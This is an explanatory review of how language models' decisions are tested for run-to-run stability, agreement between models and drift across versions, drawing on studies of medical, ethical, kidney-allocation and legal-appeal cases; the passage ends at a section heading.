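# Language models as decision-makers: how their choices are tested, compared across models and tracked across versions

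## How a language model is tested on decisions

Large language models, the computer programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by predicting one small piece at a time. Employers use them to screen job applicants, and researchers have asked them to advise on patients, settle legal disputes and review scientific papers. To test how a model makes such decisions, experimenters borrow a technique from survey research. They describe a situation, offer a short list of answers and record which one the model picks. Then they repeat the question, either unchanged or with one detail altered.

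The method needs few resources and quickly shows whether a model gives the same answer when asked again and whether another model agrees with it. It does not show whether the answer is good, though people can easily mistake consistency or agreement for quality.

### From prompt to recorded answer

A structured case is a written situation with fixed facts and permitted answers, which the experimenter gives to every model in the same words. Robinson and Burden (2025) based the cases in *Framing the Game* on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In one case, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank are lending to developing countries, and each can choose Decision A (strict conditions) or Decision B (flexible terms). If both choose A, they have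 moderate success. If only one chooses B, it gains a short-term advantage at the other's expense, and if both choose B, the partnership suffers. The prompt ends with a request for the model to decide as the fund's managing director.

The model replies with a letter and a justification. The researchers keep the letter and, in this example, record A as "cooperate" and B as "defect". They then present the story again with the labels swapped, because a model that merely tends to pick A would otherwise look cooperative. Each presentation is a separate run, meaning a new query with no memory of earlier ones.

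### Cases with and without an answer key

Some test cases have a reference answer, an outside standard for judging a decision. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports a test in which 13 systems each answered 1,273 exam-style questions three times. One of them, JEV, is a "decision model" that returns probabilities over the listed options instead of writing text. Its accuracy barely changed between runs (88.30%, 87.98% and 88.14%), but its chosen option changed on 24 questions. The reference answers let an experimenter tell which of those changes were for the worse. However, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) note in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that specialists increasingly regard such questions as insufficient for judging readiness for the clinic, since they measure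 recall more than practical usefulness.

For other cases, the only reference answer is a human judgment, such as an examiner's grade or the consensus of an expert panel. A model's score then measures how closely it matches those judgments. When the model disagrees with the panel, either one may be wrong, and the score is the same in both cases. How much the humans agree with each other also matters, which is why McKinney and colleagues treat variation between clinicians as an important comparison.

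*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) uses crisis scenarios with no agreed answer, in which a model chooses how far to escalate. In the results of August 2026, models from eight families answered each prompt five times. All five answers were identical on 43% of prompts overall, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 11% of prompts, the same model recommended no escalation in one run and a nuclear option in another. Without agreed answers, the experiment cannot rank the models by quality of judgement, but it shows that on some prompts a single query is not enough to establish what a model will recommend.

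The same task can be tested with or without labelled data. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had models score CVs against job descriptions. One of their two datasets labelled each CV as a fit or not, so they could measure accuracy. The other had no labels, so they could measure only how the scores changed.

### Four reasons an answer changes

Two answers to what looks like the same question may differ because of randomness between runs, the wording of the prompt, the choice of model or a change of version (a version is one released state of a model). *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) separates these sources of variation and adds a term for interactions between them, such as a wording that affects one model but not another. Its data cover only which brands models recommend, and Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product using the paper's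 protocol, but the same division applies to any decision.

How much each cause matters depends on the task. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three LLM judges (language models that score other models' output) rate 141 responses for safety. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average rating. Prompt wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5%, but particular combinations of wording and judge added 12.4%. Similarly, when seven models scored the same texts in *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), differences between the texts accounted for only 34.4% of the variation in scores on average.

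Wording appears to matter far more in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026), which gave eight models forced choices between values. The models repeated their choice 91.7% to 98.6% of the time when the prompt was unchanged, but consistency fell to between 57.4% and 69.2% when the experimenters told the same dilemma through five different stories. A story can affect the choice in a dilemma more than it can affect a safety label, and a new story may also bring in facts that a reasonable person would weigh. Robinson and Burden found a large effect in stories about allies in fifth-century politics. GPT-4o (the November 2024 version) cooperated in 98% of those set in the real world and 37% of those set in an imaginary one, although the payoffs were the same.

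Experimenters can also mistake randomness between runs for an effect of wording if they test each wording only once. *Brittlebench* (2026) therefore treats its estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound.

Randomness between runs often looks small in these breakdowns because flips on individual cases largely cancel in a total. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), pure repeat effects explain 0.6% of the variance across models, but that figure measures only whether one whole repeat came out better or worse than another. Messing likewise found that repeat noise was large for single items and almost vanished from the average. The noise on single items still matters to an applicant or a patient, whose outcome depends on one decision.

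### Why temperature 0 does not fix the answer

Temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of words. At each step the model computes a raw score $z$ for every token (a word or a fragment of one) in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The model then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four tokens scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the top-scoring token has a 64% chance of being chosen. Its chance rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 45% at 2. At a temperature of 0 the formula would divide by zero, so most software simply takes the top-scoring token every time. With no random draw, identical prompts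 should produce identical text.

In practice, a model given the same prompt twice often gives different answers, even when it always picks the highest-scoring token. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. The order can change between runs because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order. Other users' traffic can therefore slightly change the tokens' scores. This usually doesn't affect the answer, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores highest, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word.

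In September 2025, Horace He and his colleagues demonstrated the effect in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to the open model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". After the team rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of the arithmetic, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new routines are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

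A model can word its output differently from run to run and still reach the same decision. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) therefore ran five models ten times each and measured agreement of the raw text separately from agreement of the answer extracted from it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that numerical disturbance mainly affects tokens whose probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and that it is negligible close to 0 or 1. A verdict with a probability close to 1 should therefore stay the same, at least when it is the first thing the model writes. A model that reasons at length before answering generates many more tokens at which the text can change.

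According to Anthropic's *Method* reference page for the temperature setting, results at 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic". Many recent models have no working temperature control at all. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, found this in 33 of 205 models, including OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family and Anthropic's releases from Claude Opus 4.7 onward. Ul Haq and colleagues found in November 2026 that GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept a custom temperature when their reasoning mode is on. Dai and Fan also ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0, as a control, on a counting task near the limit of its ability. Its answers agreed across runs no more often than independent random draws with the same accuracy would have. This is a hard test, because almost every answer near that limit is a close call, but it rules out temperature 0 as a substitute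 for repeated runs.

### Stability and the number of runs

Stability is the share of repeated runs on one case that give the most common answer. If $n(a)$ of $K$ runs give answer $a$, then

$$\text{stability} = \frac{\max_a n(a)}{K}$$

*LUMOS* (2026) uses this formula with 11 runs per question and notes that the score does not depend on whether the answers are correct. Nine identical answers out of ten give a stability of 90%, even if all nine are wrong.

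Many studies report a stricter measure, the proportion of cases on which every run agreed, which depends heavily on the number of runs. If a model choosing between two answers gives one of them 90% of the time, all $n$ runs agree with probability $0.9^n + 0.1^n$.

| Runs | Chance that all agree | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 91% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 90% |

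Every row describes the same model, but a team would report unanimity on 73% of cases with three runs per case and 12% with twenty. The stability figure changes much less, though it also overstates the model's consistency when runs are few and the case is close. A model choosing at random between two options has an average stability of 75% over three runs and 59% over twenty. Because unanimity depends so heavily on the number of runs, the 43% on five runs in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* can't be compared directly with JEV's 98% on three runs, and the two also test different subjects. Atil and colleagues include the number of runs in the name of their measure, "total agreement rate at N", which is a practice worth copying.

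The number of runs needed varies from study to study. Żatuchin calculates that one or two runs per question are enough to separate 250 distinct questions reliably, but noise mostly hid the differences between five versions of one gift question even after five runs. He withdrew his earlier recommendations of fixed numbers of runs after finding that they were based on synthetic data. He now recommends running a small pilot and calculating the number of runs from the noise in its results.

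### Agreement between models

Inter-model agreement is how often different models give the same answer to the same case. The raw percentage misleads when one answer is much more common than the other, because two models that both nearly always say yes will coincide most of the time whatever they make of the individual cases. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

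It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two models each say yes to 90 of 100 cases and give the same answer on 84. By chance alone, both would say yes on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both no on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. Both models say yes to 82 cases and no to only 2, so each accepts eight of the ten cases the other rejects. If each model had said yes to half the cases, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

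This version, Cohen's kappa, compares two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to several. Robinson and Burden tested three models from late 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. The models cooperated at broadly similar rates across most kinds of story, but they disagreed a good deal about which individual stories to cooperate in. Their Fleiss' kappa on individual stories was 0.514, which is only moderate agreement.

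### Stable and wrong

Stability and kappa between models both compare model answers only with other model answers. *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026), a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, adds an outside reference. It distinguishes stability from correctness (agreement with the reference), prompt sensitivity (change under a new wording) and output validity (whether the answer is a permitted one). GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 each received a table of gene measurements and had to select genes by stated statistical rules, ten times per prompt at temperature 0. A standard statistics program supplied the reference.

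When asked for the 20 most promising of 127 borderline genes, each model returned its own list unchanged in all ten runs. Gemini's list matched the reference list completely. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the overlap with the reference was 0.14 for GPT-5.2 and zero for Claude. On another ranking prompt, Claude produced 20 gene names per run that were not in the table.

Some of these results are weaker evidence than they appear. The models had to weigh both effect size and statistical significance under the prompt, but the reference ranking used significance alone, so GPT-5.2 may have lost marks for following instructions. The wording test has a similar flaw. One prompt calls for a balance of the two criteria, while its supposed paraphrase puts effect size first, a difference in emphasis that Riasat acknowledges. Gemini's lists for the two prompts overlapped by only 0.08, but a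 careful human might also have changed the list. The invented genes are errors under any reading of the prompt, and they recurred across runs.

### Comparing two versions

Providers replace their models every few months. Some let users request a particular dated version, called a snapshot, by name. Version drift is a change in answers to identical cases when one version replaces another. To detect it, an experimenter has to give both versions the same cases in the same words under the same settings.

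One run of each version is not enough to detect drift, because a model's answers can vary between runs. If a model gives its usual answer to a two-way choice 90% of the time, two runs of the same version will differ on 18% of cases on average (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Finding 18 changed answers in 100 between an old and a new version of that model is therefore not evidence of drift. Repeated runs of each version show how much its answers vary when the model hasn't changed, and only change beyond that counts as drift.

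Ul Haq and colleagues applied this logic to a different change, adding a name or a demographic detail to a CV. With GPT-6 Luna, these edits pushed between 24.5% and 50.0% of top-five candidates off the shortlist, but rerunning the unedited CVs seven times displaced 29.6% on average. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the edits displaced 3.7% to 14.8%, and reruns without edits displaced 18.3%. The models may still be biased, but results vary so much between runs that a single run could not show whether they are.

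Settings need the same care, since defaults can change between versions. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the model runs at medium effort when a request doesn't specify a level, whereas Claude Opus 5 ran at high. A team that relied on the default and changed only the model's name in its code would be comparing the versions at different effort levels. Setting the level explicitly helps, although Opus 5.5 tends to think more than Opus 5 at the same setting. Thinking also can't be turned off in Opus 5.5, so results from Opus 5 with thinking off have no matching condition on the newer model.

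Żatuchin points out that providers can change the batching, numerical precision, safety filters or routing behind a snapshot without changing its version name. Earlier baseline runs may therefore no longer reflect how the old version behaves, so it is safer to run the old and new versions side by side while the provider still offers both.

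## Medical decisions without an agreed answer

Hospital doctors face many decisions with no agreed answer, such as whether to give blood to a patient just below the usual threshold, or whether to send home a patient with one abnormal test result. Guidelines leave these decisions to judgement, and competent doctors differ. Researchers therefore can't mark a model's answer to such a case right or wrong, but they can check how consistent it is, whether other models give the same answer, and how it compares with what doctors or members of the public choose.

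### Four decisions on a hospital ward

Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) put four such cases to six models in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*. Five were general-purpose models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-o1), and the sixth, OpenEvidence, specialises in medicine. The team used the public websites at their default settings between 24 March and 8 April 2025. They began every session by telling the model it was an expert hospitalist (a doctor who treats inpatients) and asking what it would do and why. They ran each case five times on each model, for a total of 120 responses.

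The first patient has heart failure and a low blood count, and the question is whether to transfuse him. The second is a woman at risk of stroke whose doctors have just sealed a bleeding ulcer. She wants to go home, and the model must decide whether she should restart the anticoagulant apixaban before she leaves. The third is recovering from pneumonia and also wants to go home, but his creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, has risen from 1.6 to 1.85 since the day before. The fourth has to stop apixaban for a procedure on her arteries, and her doctors could "bridge" the gap with a different anticoagulant.

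| Decision | Majority answers of the six models | Models unanimous over five runs | Lowest stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuse? | 4 transfuse, 2 observe (67% / 33%) | 2 | 0.60 |
| Restart apixaban? | 3 restart, 3 hold (50% / 50%) | 2 | 0.60 |
| Discharge today? | 3 discharge, 3 delay (50% / 50%) | 4 | 0.80 |
| Bridge? | 1 bridge, 5 do not (17% / 83%) | 4 | 0.60 |

With five runs and two possible answers, the lowest possible stability is 0.60, a three-to-two split. Six of the 24 combinations of model and case had that score, and twelve gave the same answer every time. OpenEvidence never changed its answer within a case, while Grok changed its answer at least once on every case. No two models gave the same majority answers on all four cases, so a doctor could not have treated one model as a substitute for another.

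Some of this disagreement comes from sorting long answers into yes and no. Landon and colleagues counted "I would definitely" and "I would lean toward" as the same recommendation. For the ulcer patient, OpenEvidence's answer was that restarting apixaban was reasonable, but that waiting up to seven days could be too. Grok's answer was to wait until four to seven days after the endoscopy. These count as opposite answers, although the patient could be back on the drug within a week under either one.

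A model can get facts wrong even in a case without an agreed decision. Gemini recommended keeping the pneumonia patient in hospital in all five runs, which may be a defensible choice, but its argument consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury. Grok was less consistent on bridging, favouring it in three runs of five, and no other model favoured it. But only Grok noticed that this patient's stroke risk was higher than that of the people in the BRIDGE trial, which doctors often cite against bridging.

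### How the models weighed the transfusion

The transfusion patient is a 58-year-old man with heart failure, coronary artery disease and chronic kidney disease. His haemoglobin stays between 7 and 7.5 grams per decilitre from his arrival until the sixth day, when it falls to 6.9. A common rule is to transfuse below 7, but a transfusion adds fluid to the circulation, which a failing heart may not cope with.

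GPT-o1, Grok, Gemini and OpenEvidence recommended transfusing, and all four stressed that the value was below 7. GPT-4o and Claude recommended observing him, stressing the danger of fluid overload and the fact that he seemed stable. The two sides raised mostly the same considerations but differed in how much weight they gave a threshold that the patient had only just crossed. GPT-o1 and Grok also mentioned fluid overload, and they addressed it by recommending a single unit of blood, which Grok wanted to run slowly alongside a diuretic. Models on both sides pointed to his heart disease. GPT-4o cited the guidelines of the American Association of Blood Banks in advising observation, while Grok and OpenEvidence cited the same association in advising transfusion.

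Four of the models also gave weight to the patient's lack of symptoms, although the vignette doesn't mention whether the patient had any. A doctor could find out by asking the patient.

Classifying each model by its majority answer makes the models look further apart than they were. Claude counts as "observe" and Grok as "transfuse", but Claude recommended transfusion in two of five runs and Grok in three. Switching one of Claude's "observe" runs or one of Grok's "transfuse" runs would have given both models the same majority answer. The models differed more clearly in tone, with those that favoured transfusion tending to be brief and definite, while those that favoured waiting wrote longer answers and hedged more.

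### Sixty ethics dilemmas

A larger study, published a year later, is less alarming. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 dilemmas about clinical practice, medical technology, research ethics and public health. Each describes a proposed action in a sentence or two (median 18 words) and calls for a yes or no. They ran every case three times at temperature 0 on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama-3-8B. The temperature setting probably had no effect on GPT-5, since Dai and Fan found no working temperature control in that model family. Of 900 planned outputs, 897 contained a valid answer. The other three were Claude's refusals of a single case.

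The share of yes answers was 44.4% for DeepSeek-R1, 42.4% for Claude, 38.9% for both GPT-5 and Gemini, and 16.7% for Llama. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the differences between Llama and the other four were statistically significant. A yes endorses the proposed action, which might be cautious or bold depending on the case, so Llama's low yes rate doesn't make it the most cautious model.

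Each model's majority answer matched another model's 79% of the time on average across the 59 cases that all five answered, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.55. Kappa is lower because it discounts the agreement expected by chance. About 64% of the majority answers were no, so two models answering no at that rate without reading the cases would still agree on roughly 54% of them. The models' actual agreement was 25 percentage points above that level, a little over half of the possible 46.

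Llama also accounts for much of the disagreement. The five models were unanimous on 32 cases and split four to one on 19, with Llama the one that differed in 13 of those 19. The other four models were unanimous on 45 of the 59 cases, and pairs of them agreed about 87% of the time on average. A hospital choosing among the larger models would therefore find them more alike than the headline figure suggests. Llama gave the same answer in all three runs of every case, so repeating the questions would not have revealed that it was the outlier.

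Models that gave the same answer did not always give the same reasons. Two investigators sorted all 897 outputs by whether the stated reason supported the answer, supported it conditionally or contradicted it. They then compared the models' reasons on 14 cases with a unanimous answer, seven yes and seven no. In two of the seven "no" cases, the main justifications differed materially. Fourteen cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but such differences matter to an ethics committee, which needs to know what an objection is as well as how many models share it.

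### Why the two studies differ

Agreement between models differs greatly between the two studies, even on the same measures. When the majority answers in Landon and colleagues are analysed as in the later study, pairs of models agree in 29 of 60 comparisons (48%), which gives a kappa of about −0.04, no better than chance. This figure is very rough because it comes from only four cases, but it is far below the later study's 0.55.

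The studies also differ in stability, which Mitsuyama and colleagues define as the share of cases on which all three runs agreed. Their overall figure was 94%, ranging from 85% for DeepSeek-R1 to 100% for Claude and Llama. In the hospital study, all five runs agreed for 50% of model-case pairs. The different number of runs explains only part of the gap, since three runs picked at random from each set of five would have agreed about 63% of the time.

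Case selection probably explains much of the rest. Landon and colleagues looked for decisions on which guidelines give little direction and doctors are known to vary. The ethics cases were more mixed, and the researchers classed 17 as easy, 35 as medium and 8 as hard. But these labels are a poor guide to where models disagree. Raw agreement was 75% on the easy cases and 80% on the hard ones, a difference well within the uncertainty for such small groups.

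The form of the answer may also affect its stability. The ethics prompt required a yes or no in the first line, followed by the reason. The hospital prompt let the model explain itself freely, which leaves more room for runs to diverge before the verdict. The least stable model in the hospital study was Grok, which wrote by far the longest answers, and the least stable in the ethics study was DeepSeek-R1, which writes out lengthy reasoning before it answers. Neither result shows that length caused the instability, since the models differ in many other ways.

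The websites add another difference, because a company can attach its own instructions or search results to a user's question. Gemini cited a web page for lay readers in one of its answers about anticoagulants. The hospital study also used older models. Nobody has tested the same models on the four hospital vignettes using the ethics study's prompt and settings, which would be an easy way to find out how much each factor contributes.

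### Choosing who gets the kidney

A third study provides some evidence about only one of the factors, temperature. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, presented at the FAccT conference in June 2026, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to choose between two patients who both needed the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption or number of dependents. Each model judged 14 such pairs in 60 separate sessions, at a temperature of 1.

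Despite that setting, the models rarely varied their choices. On average, between 0.2% and 6.2% of answers differed from the model's most common choice, depending on the model. A temperature of 1 is therefore not enough by itself to produce the reversals seen on the hospital ward, at least when a model only has to name a patient. However, earlier questions and answers stayed in the model's context during each session, which may have made its choices more consistent.

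The researchers also repeated the test at temperatures of 0 and 2, and most preferences stayed the same. But on two of the pairs, several models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, always chose one patient at temperatures 0 and 2 and always chose the other at temperature 1. Temperature only adds randomness, so it should not produce that pattern, and something else probably differed between the runs.

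People who had answered the same 14 questions were more divided, and 17.3% of their choices went against the majority. According to Fetzer's *Who gets the kidney?* (2026), Penn State's account of the work, these participants had no specified medical training, so the comparison is with the public, not with transplant doctors. When the patients differed only in age or drinking, models and people mostly agreed, favouring the younger patient and the lighter drinker. They disagreed over dependents, with Claude 3.5 Haiku tending to favour the patient with fewer and most people favouring the one with more. The answers about dependents were also the least robust, since describing patient B before patient A changed Haiku's preference in 36% of the pairs.

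A second experiment tested how models weigh one attribute against another. It used eight patient profiles that combined young or old, rare or frequent drinker, and healthy or with a history of cancer. The 289 human participants generally put age ahead of drinking but sometimes passed over a young patient who drank frequently and had a history of cancer. DeepSeek's two models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the one who drank less. Such rules are perfectly stable, but they also mean that differences in the other attributes cannot change the choice.

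Dickerson and colleagues then compared clear-cut cases with contested ones. When one patient was better placed on every attribute, more than 90% of people typically agreed on whom to choose, and the models chose the same patient. On cases that divide people, most models often favoured the patient that the majority of people did not choose. This supports the idea that much of the difference between the hospital and ethics studies comes from the choice of cases.

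### When the only difference is blame

Three of the same researchers later found what looks like indecision in models. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. In the test, patients A and B need the same kidney and have the same prospects. They differ only in that patient B used to drink heavily, smoke or take drugs. The model can choose either patient or "decide randomly".

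In earlier research with human participants, 67.6% gave the kidney to patient A. The models decided randomly in 82.6% of trials. In a related set of cases, the models and people rated patients like B almost equally responsible for their own behaviour, averaging 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But the models rated it more unfair to decide on the basis of that behaviour, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people.

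In the earlier kidney study, models had almost never chosen to flip a coin. Hosseini and colleagues tested whether the wording explained the change by offering five models a coin flip in place of a random decision. The models still chose it in 73.5% of trials, compared with 79.3% under the original wording. The likelier explanation is that the cases differ, since models will prefer one patient over another because of age, health or dependents, but apparently not because of past misconduct.

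The preference for chance weakened when the researchers put each question in a separate conversation, with random decisions falling from 83% to 64%. Not every model preferred chance, and Llama 4 Scout gave the kidney to patient A almost every time. Still, the result makes it harder to interpret a coin flip as a sign of doubt. A model that picks the lottery in nearly every trial, and calls the alternative unfair, is applying a rule about equal treatment. Unlike people, most of the models were not divided between favouring patient A and leaving the decision to chance.

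### Doctors disagree too

The models may split on such cases only because the field is unsettled and doctors would split too. Landon and colleagues largely accept this point and call the variation between models unsurprising. But they did not put their vignettes to doctors, so their data can't show whether a 50/50 split among models matches the split in the profession.

Soerensen, Froeslev-Friis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification*, collected classifications from both anaesthetists and language models. The society's scale grades a patient's health before an operation, with higher classes for more serious disease, and anaesthetists often disagree about borderline patients. In November 2025, 228 anaesthetists from Denmark, England and India classified 20 written cases. In January 2026, the researchers gave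 the same cases to ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Perplexity, nine times each over three days. The reference answer was the class that most anaesthetists chose.

On average, only 62% of the anaesthetists chose the consensus class, so a typical panel member would match the consensus on about 12 of the 20 cases. ChatGPT matched it on 18, and Gemini and Claude on 17. The paper reports 15 for Perplexity, but its table of the models' usual answers gives 18. By this measure, the models were more conventional than the average panel member. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also matched the consensus on all five cases where at least 70% of the panel agreed.

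When the models' answers differed from the majority's, a large minority of the anaesthetists had often chosen the same class as the models. In one case 54% of the anaesthetists chose class III and 35% chose class IV, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all usually chose IV. In another, 54% chose III and 41% chose II, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity usually chose II. Scoring each answer against the majority counts these as errors, although in an operating theatre they would be seen as an ordinary difference of opinion.

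Chatbots' choices can also be compared with clinical guidelines, as well as with what most doctors choose. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* (Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with 201 Greek endocrinologists and with the American and European guidelines then in force. One of the 12 cases is a 60-year-old woman with a 7-millimetre thyroid cancer that shows no sign of having spread. The doctors' most common choice, at 47%, was to remove the whole thyroid, while 31% preferred to monitor the tumour, as the guidelines favoured. The chatbots chose monitoring in six of seven answers.

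In April 2024, ChatGPT and Copilot matched the doctors' most popular answer in only two of the 12 cases, and Gemini in three. They matched the guidelines more often, and by March 2025 ChatGPT and Copilot did so in ten cases. The scoring exaggerates this contrast, because in five cases the researchers accepted either of two answers as consistent with the guidelines, but only one answer could be the doctors' most popular. For example, ChatGPT twice answered that it was "likely" to recommend radioactive iodine where most doctors said "very likely". Both answers were consistent with the guidelines, but ChatGPT's counted as a disagreement with the doctors. Some of the differences are still substantial, and Effraimidis and colleagues attribute part of them to doctors who have been slow to adopt less aggressive treatment, so when a model disagrees with most doctors, its answer may be the one with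 better evidence behind it.

The chatbots also often disagreed with one another, with any two giving the same answer on 33% to 67% of the cases, depending on the pair and the date. Over the 11 months, ChatGPT changed its answer on 4 cases, Copilot on 5 and Gemini on 7. The underlying versions changed between dates, but the study collected only one set of answers per date, so it can't separate the effect of an update from ordinary variation between runs.

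Disagreement on a contested case is not evidence of error, whether it is between two models or between a model and most doctors. The objection is sound on that point, but it doesn't apply to a model that changes its recommendation when nothing about the patient has changed. Doctors may do that too, but none of the three studies in clinical medicine asked the same doctor the same question twice, so there is no human figure to compare with Grok's.

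The objection also leaves out the effect of many people consulting the same model. Twenty anaesthetists in a hospital have different views on borderline patients, and colleagues can argue about them. If all twenty rely on one model with a fixed interpretation of the scale, every borderline patient is rated according to that interpretation.

### Whether a model shows doubt

A useful adviser would point out when a profession is divided. Landon and colleagues report that no model's answers explicitly mentioned the uncertainty built into their four cases. The general-purpose models' answers covered risks and benefits, and some hedged, but OpenEvidence gave short, authoritative directions that a busy doctor could easily take for settled practice.

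The anaesthesia study allows a more direct comparison, because both the doctors and the models could add a request for more information or a physical examination to their classification. Averaged over the 20 cases, 24% of the anaesthetists asked for more information and 32% asked for an examination. Perplexity chose at least one of these options in 22% of its runs, ChatGPT in 9%, Gemini in 5% and Claude in none. The prompt told the models to assume nothing beyond the text, so the low figures don't come from an instruction to fill in gaps.

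For three of the systems, a change of answer between repeated runs was a fair sign that doctors would disagree about the case. Gemini changed its classification on only one of the 20 cases, which split the anaesthetists 54% to 35% between classes III and IV. It also asked for more information or an examination in two-thirds of its runs on that case. ChatGPT's answers varied most on the case that split the panel 54% to 41%, and Perplexity's varied most on three cases where no more than 55% of the panel chose the same class. Claude gave the same class in all nine runs of every case, including the ones that divided the panel, so this method does not work for it.

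Asking a model how sure it is seems less promising. In the ethics study, each model rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 1. Gemini had the highest median, 0.95, although its answer changed between runs on 10% of cases. Claude had the lowest, 0.75, and never changed an answer. Confidence that an answer is right is different from the tendency to repeat it, and Gemini's higher confidence did not mean steadier advice. Without reference answers, nobody can test whether either model's confidence is justified.

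Training can make a model express doubt more often, but not necessarily in the same cases as people do. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 3,960 choices that people had made in kidney cases, some of which included a coin flip as an option. The models became 13 to 21 percentage points more accurate at predicting the same people's choices in new cases. None had chosen to flip a coin before the training, but afterwards they did so often. However, more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin.

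## Legal disputes and model judges

Judges also decide questions on which competent professionals disagree, but a court has to give an official answer. When a three-judge panel of an American appeals court splits two to one, the majority decides the appeal and the dissenting judge explains in a separate opinion why they disagree. Researchers can use the winning side as the reference answer, and the split is good evidence that the question was hard.

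### Five hundred split appeals

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, turned 500 of these split decisions into structured cases. They took the decisions from the federal Courts of Appeals, one level below the Supreme Court. They excluded lawsuits based on state law, which differs from state to state, as well as the shortest opinions, which tend to depend on simple procedural points, and the longest, which are hard to condense.

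OpenAI's o1 rewrote each decision as five paragraphs, averaging 665 words in total. Three give the facts, and the other two give the best arguments for each side. The researchers told o1 to present the two sides with equal strength and not to hint at how the majority had ruled. They also had it change the names of people and organisations, because the original opinions were almost certainly in the training data of the models under test. The names of states and government agencies stayed the same. Each question ended by asking the model under test to think step by step about which party should win, and a follow-up query obtained a clear answer.

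Three models from 2024 answered every question 20 times at temperature 0.

| Model | Questions with conflicting answers | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (002) | 50.4% | 46.4% |

One dissenting answer in 20 is enough to put a question in the middle column. GPT-4o and Gemini had a disproportionate number of questions with stability just below 100%, which means that many of their conflicts came from rare dissenting answers. Claude had fewer conflicts, and they did not cluster just below 100%.

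The researchers also ran o1 on 50 of the questions. Although its temperature is fixed at 1, it gave conflicting answers on only 14 of them (28%, plus or minus 12 points), probably a lower rate than GPT-4o's at temperature 0.

Most of the instability was specific to each model. If the three models' instability had been independent, all three would have been unstable on about 11 or 12 questions by chance. The actual number was 24, about twice as many but still under 5% of the set. The correlations between one model's stability and another's ranged from 0.12 to 0.18, and even at 0.18 one model's stability accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other's. A lawyer who saw that GPT-4o was unstable on a question would therefore have learned little about whether Claude was too. The choice of cases may lower these correlations, since every case had already split a court. Adding easy questions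 would probably increase the overlap, since all three models would presumably be stable on them.

### Sound arguments for opposite outcomes

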